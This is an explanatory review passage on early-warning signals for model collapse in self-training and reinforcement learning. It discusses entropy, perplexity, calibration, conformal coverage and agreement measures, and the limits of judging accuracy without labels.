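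The paper reports that the alarm came before the collapse in all five runs, but its quartiles contradict this. The quartiles for the alarm are generations 4 and 6, and those for the collapse are both generation 6, so in at least one run the alarm did not come before the collapse.

The lead also depends on the thresholds, because entropy has to change by a factor of two and perplexity by a factor of five. Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, once with only generated text and once with 10% real text.

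| Generation | Entropy, generated text only | Perplexity, generated text only | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

With only generated text, entropy fell below 1.74, half its starting value, at generation 4. This was three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum, but perplexity had already more than doubled. With 10% real text, entropy fell below the same threshold at generation 2, but this was a false alarm, because perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended below its starting value.

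Early warning would be useful because later repair may be less effective. In one run of the first experiment, a small amount of real text brought perplexity down to 57 from the generation 4 checkpoint, but only to 124 from generation 8. Zhang also built a controller that used less generated text when the signals worsened, and it prevented collapse. Randomly shuffling the controller's schedule worked equally well, and a constant share of generated text equal to the schedule's average worked slightly better. The benefit therefore seems to have come from using less generated text, not from the timing of the reductions.

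*Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that entropy-based warnings cannot work because collapse, in the class of models it analyses, is an abrupt transition without the growing fluctuations that precede gradual ones. The GPT-2 run does not fit this argument well, because its entropy had fallen by 39% at generation 3, while perplexity was still below its starting value.

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, entropy can rise instead of falling. In the runs that YSS and colleagues studied, reward collapsed as entropy rose. An alarm for low entropy would not have gone off, and an alarm for high entropy would have gone off only at about the same time as the collapse.

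*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account, is more optimistic. It reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before reward visibly breaks, and that the best single predictor is token entropy falling from about 0.4 to below 0.05. To judge that rule, a developer would also need to know how many healthy runs show the same drop.

That count matters because most runs may be healthy. Suppose one run in ten collapses, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 20% of the others. Out of 100 runs, 9 that collapse and 18 that don't will set off the alarm, so two alarms in three are false. None of these studies followed enough healthy runs to estimate the real false-alarm rate.

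### Calibration and coverage

Sumit and colleagues tested whether self-training damages calibration in an earlier round than it damages accuracy. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs, with a minimum effect of 0.02. One of the three seeds supported the hypothesis, and the other two were undetermined. Accuracy did not degrade in any run, so even the supporting seed does not show that worse calibration predicts a later loss of accuracy.

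The test was also insensitive because the starting model was already so confident that its raw calibration error had little room to rise. In two seeds, the change was too small to count. Relative to a calibrated start, the model did become overconfident, but the team distinguished overall confidence from ranking only after seeing the data.

Entropy in the same loop fell by 60% in four rounds, so Zhang's halving rule would have raised an alarm. That would have been a false alarm about average accuracy, but the most confident answers did contain more mistakes by the end. In the variant with one pass and no top-p cutoff, entropy stayed flat while the model became underconfident, so the rule would have missed the change.

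*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, though its models were fine-tuned on one labelled task after another instead of by self-training. It measured coverage, the share of new questions for which a set of candidate answers contains the true one. Conformal prediction builds each set from all the answers whose probability is above a cutoff, and uses labelled examples to choose a cutoff that should give 90% coverage.

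The team trained five models on seven sequences of classification tasks and kept each task's original cutoff. On average, coverage fell by 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. The paper reports an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, although dividing these two averages gives about 3.8.

Its most striking example is weaker evidence than it looks. After Pythia-1.4B trained on an unrelated task, its coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But the model started at 30% accuracy, no better than guessing among MNLI's three labels, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. Coverage then recovered to between 67% and 100% over the next five tasks, one of which was MNLI.

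Coverage can fall even when accuracy does not, because accuracy depends only on which answer is most likely, while coverage depends on the exact probability of the true answer. In the Pythia-1.4B experiment, shifts in the distribution of that probability explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, and changes in accuracy explained 18%.

Measuring coverage and the shift behind it requires true labels. Without them, a developer can still track the average size of the answer sets, which shrink as a model sharpens, but can't tell whether the sets still contain the true answer. Refitting each cutoff on 200 labelled examples per task reduced the average coverage loss to 1.5 points.

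### Entropy surges at collapse

In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) looked for a more detailed signal than average entropy. They trained four models without known answers, rewarding either short responses or low total token entropy. Most runs improved at first, partly because more responses finished within the limit of about 4,000 tokens, but later collapsed.

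The team sorted tokens into two or three groups according to how their entropy changed during training. They then plotted each response as a point whose coordinates were the average entropy of its tokens in each group. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains every point so far, and it grows when responses have new combinations of entropies.

The hull's growth rate surged around the collapse. At the peak, a median of 47% of responses lay outside the earlier hull. The surge coincided with the drop in accuracy in most runs and followed it in the rest, so Zhang, Cheng and Chu call the result "a retrospective description of collapse".

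The method would be hard to turn into an alarm, because it sorts the tokens using data from the whole run. The team also tested the models only every five steps, so a lead of less than five steps could have been missed. Collapse can be fast. In one run of Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 38.75% at step 165 to zero at step 180. After a collapse, the degenerate responses add few new points and the growth rate drops again, so a low rate can mean that the model is healthy or that it collapsed some time ago.

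Response length is easier to track, but a drop in length did not always accompany a drop in accuracy. In a run with a 16,000-token limit, average length fell from 11,310 to 8,015 tokens by step 65 while accuracy stayed at about 25%. Accuracy then collapsed as responses became even shorter.

### Model Collapse Step

Training with majority-vote rewards tends to raise accuracy at first and then make it collapse. He et al. use the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their measure, Model Collapse Step, is the first training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Because it is known only once a run has collapsed, it can help researchers choose a starting model but can't warn them of collapse during that run.

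They tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. Models that lasted longer generally gained more from training with true answers. The paper charts this relationship but gives no correlation coefficient. Because the results fall into two clusters, they are better for distinguishing weak candidates from strong ones than for ranking them exactly.

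The seven short runs took 662 steps in total. He et al. estimate that they used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training, which is 5.6 times as many. The estimate for the short runs assumes 32 prompts per step. The paper's default is 64, which would double the tokens used in the short runs and reduce the ratio to 2.8.

He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no true answers. That is correct for the training, but not for the measurement. They define reward accuracy over $M$ prompts with $N$ rollouts each as

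$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_{\text{vote}}(y_{i,j}) = r_{\text{true}}(y_{i,j})\bigr],$$

where $r_{\text{vote}}$ is 1 if a rollout matches the majority answer and $r_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if it matches the known answer. Nobody can compute the second reward without an answer key.

Without labels, a developer can observe how often rollouts agree, but not whether their answers are wrong. When all eight rollouts for a prompt agree, the two rewards always match if the answer is right and never match if it is wrong. Reward accuracy below 1% therefore requires nearly complete agreement on answers that are nearly all wrong.

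Agreement alone is a poor substitute, because it also rose to nearly 100% in the same team's stable run on 32 problems. Even reward accuracy, which is measured against true answers, could have given a false alarm about a model's general ability. In the run on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, no majority answer was right after step 100, yet accuracy on other benchmarks improved.

A more promising label-free check would compare a model's answers across prompts. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues described gave the same final answer to almost every problem. If a model gives the same number for most of a varied set of maths problems, most of those answers must be wrong. This check would catch only that kind of collapse, and the studies described here have not tested it as a warning signal.

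### Why unlabeled outputs do not determine accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 200 two-option questions. All three have a confidence of 0.95 on one set of 100 questions and 0.65 on the other 100. They differ only in how many answers they get right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
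| Right answers at confidence 0.95 | 95 | 65 | 65 |
| Right answers at confidence 0.65 | 65 | 65 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Models A, B and C have identical entropy and confidence on every question, but the accuracy of A and B differs by 15 points. C is as accurate as A, but its confidence is higher on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Entropy and confidence alone therefore cannot distinguish the three models.

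Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They consider a developer who has labeled data from one source and unlabeled data from another. The developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the second source only if the available data and some assumption together establish how the correct answers in that source depend on the inputs. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change between the two sources.

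Accuracy estimates can still be good under a suitable assumption. The same paper introduces average thresholded confidence. If a model gets 70 of 100 labeled questions right, the method sets a threshold so that 30 of the model's confidence scores fall below it. If 60 of 100 unlabeled answers score above that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 60%. In tests on image and language data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

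The method assumes that the threshold separates the same share of right and wrong answers on both sets, and that the model stays fixed. Self-training changes the model, which breaks the second assumption, and can also break the first. If training makes the model more confident without changing any answers, so that 80 of the 100 unlabeled answers pass the old threshold, the estimated accuracy rises to 80% while the actual accuracy stays at 60%.

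Refitting the threshold on the labeled questions at every checkpoint would correct for a general rise in confidence, but it would not help if training reinforced errors mainly on the unlabeled questions. Entropy matching, which assumes that the right level of uncertainty stays the same, has a similar limit.

Intrinsic rewards make the problem worse, because training then acts directly on the signal and agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

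Even the direction of the link between entropy and accuracy depends on an assumption. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) treats higher entropy before reinforcement learning as a sign of higher accuracy. Its analysis assumes one correct outcome with probability $p$ and a fixed spread among the wrong ones, with entropy $H_{\text{wrong}}$. Total entropy then changes with accuracy at the rate

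$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p} - H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

If $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is 1 nat, entropy rises until accuracy reaches 27%, then falls as accuracy increases further. Entropy is about 1.2 nats at both 10% and 47% accuracy.

Even without further training, a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more samples. The models made 17 errors in total, and in six of these all the samples agreed. Stated confidence distinguished correct answers from errors better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. But asking for the confidence again in equivalent words changed the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. A developer who rewords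 the question between checkpoints could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a change in the model.

### Reading several signals together

Comparing several signals can help narrow down what has happened, especially on a probe set that mixes random choices, unanswerable questions and problems from the training subject. The table gives plausible interpretations of some combinations of signals.

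| What the developer sees | What it suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy jumps, responses hit the length limit and final answers disappear | The run is breaking down | The cause |
| Samples agree, and unrelated problems get the same answer | Collapse onto a stock answer | How much ability remains |
| Samples agree, and answers still differ between problems | The model has settled on an answer to each problem | Whether the answers are right |
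| Entropy falls on new maths problems but not on coin flips | Narrowing mostly limited to maths | Whether the model has learned or locked in errors |
| Entropy falls on every kind of probe | General sharpening | Whether accuracy has changed |
| Entropy stays level everywhere | No general narrowing | Whether calibration or individual answers have changed |

The first two patterns are the easiest to act on because the output is visibly broken. A model that gives fluent, varied and confident wrong answers is much harder to detect. Adding more measures of certainty doesn't solve this, since models A and B would match on all of them.

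Several alarms at once are also weaker evidence than they seem, because entropy, token-probability confidence and agreement can all respond to the same sharpening. If each of three alarms went off in 10% of healthy runs, all three would go off together in only 0.1% of healthy runs if they were independent, but in 10% if they always went off together.

A developer can still use unlabeled signals to choose which answers to check. Suppose a probe set shows that the model has recently settled on a single answer to each of a group of questions. If 30% of those answers are wrong, checking ten at random will find at least one error 97% of the time. If only 5% are wrong, ten checks will find an error 40% of the time, and the developer would need to check about 59 answers for a 95% chance of finding one.
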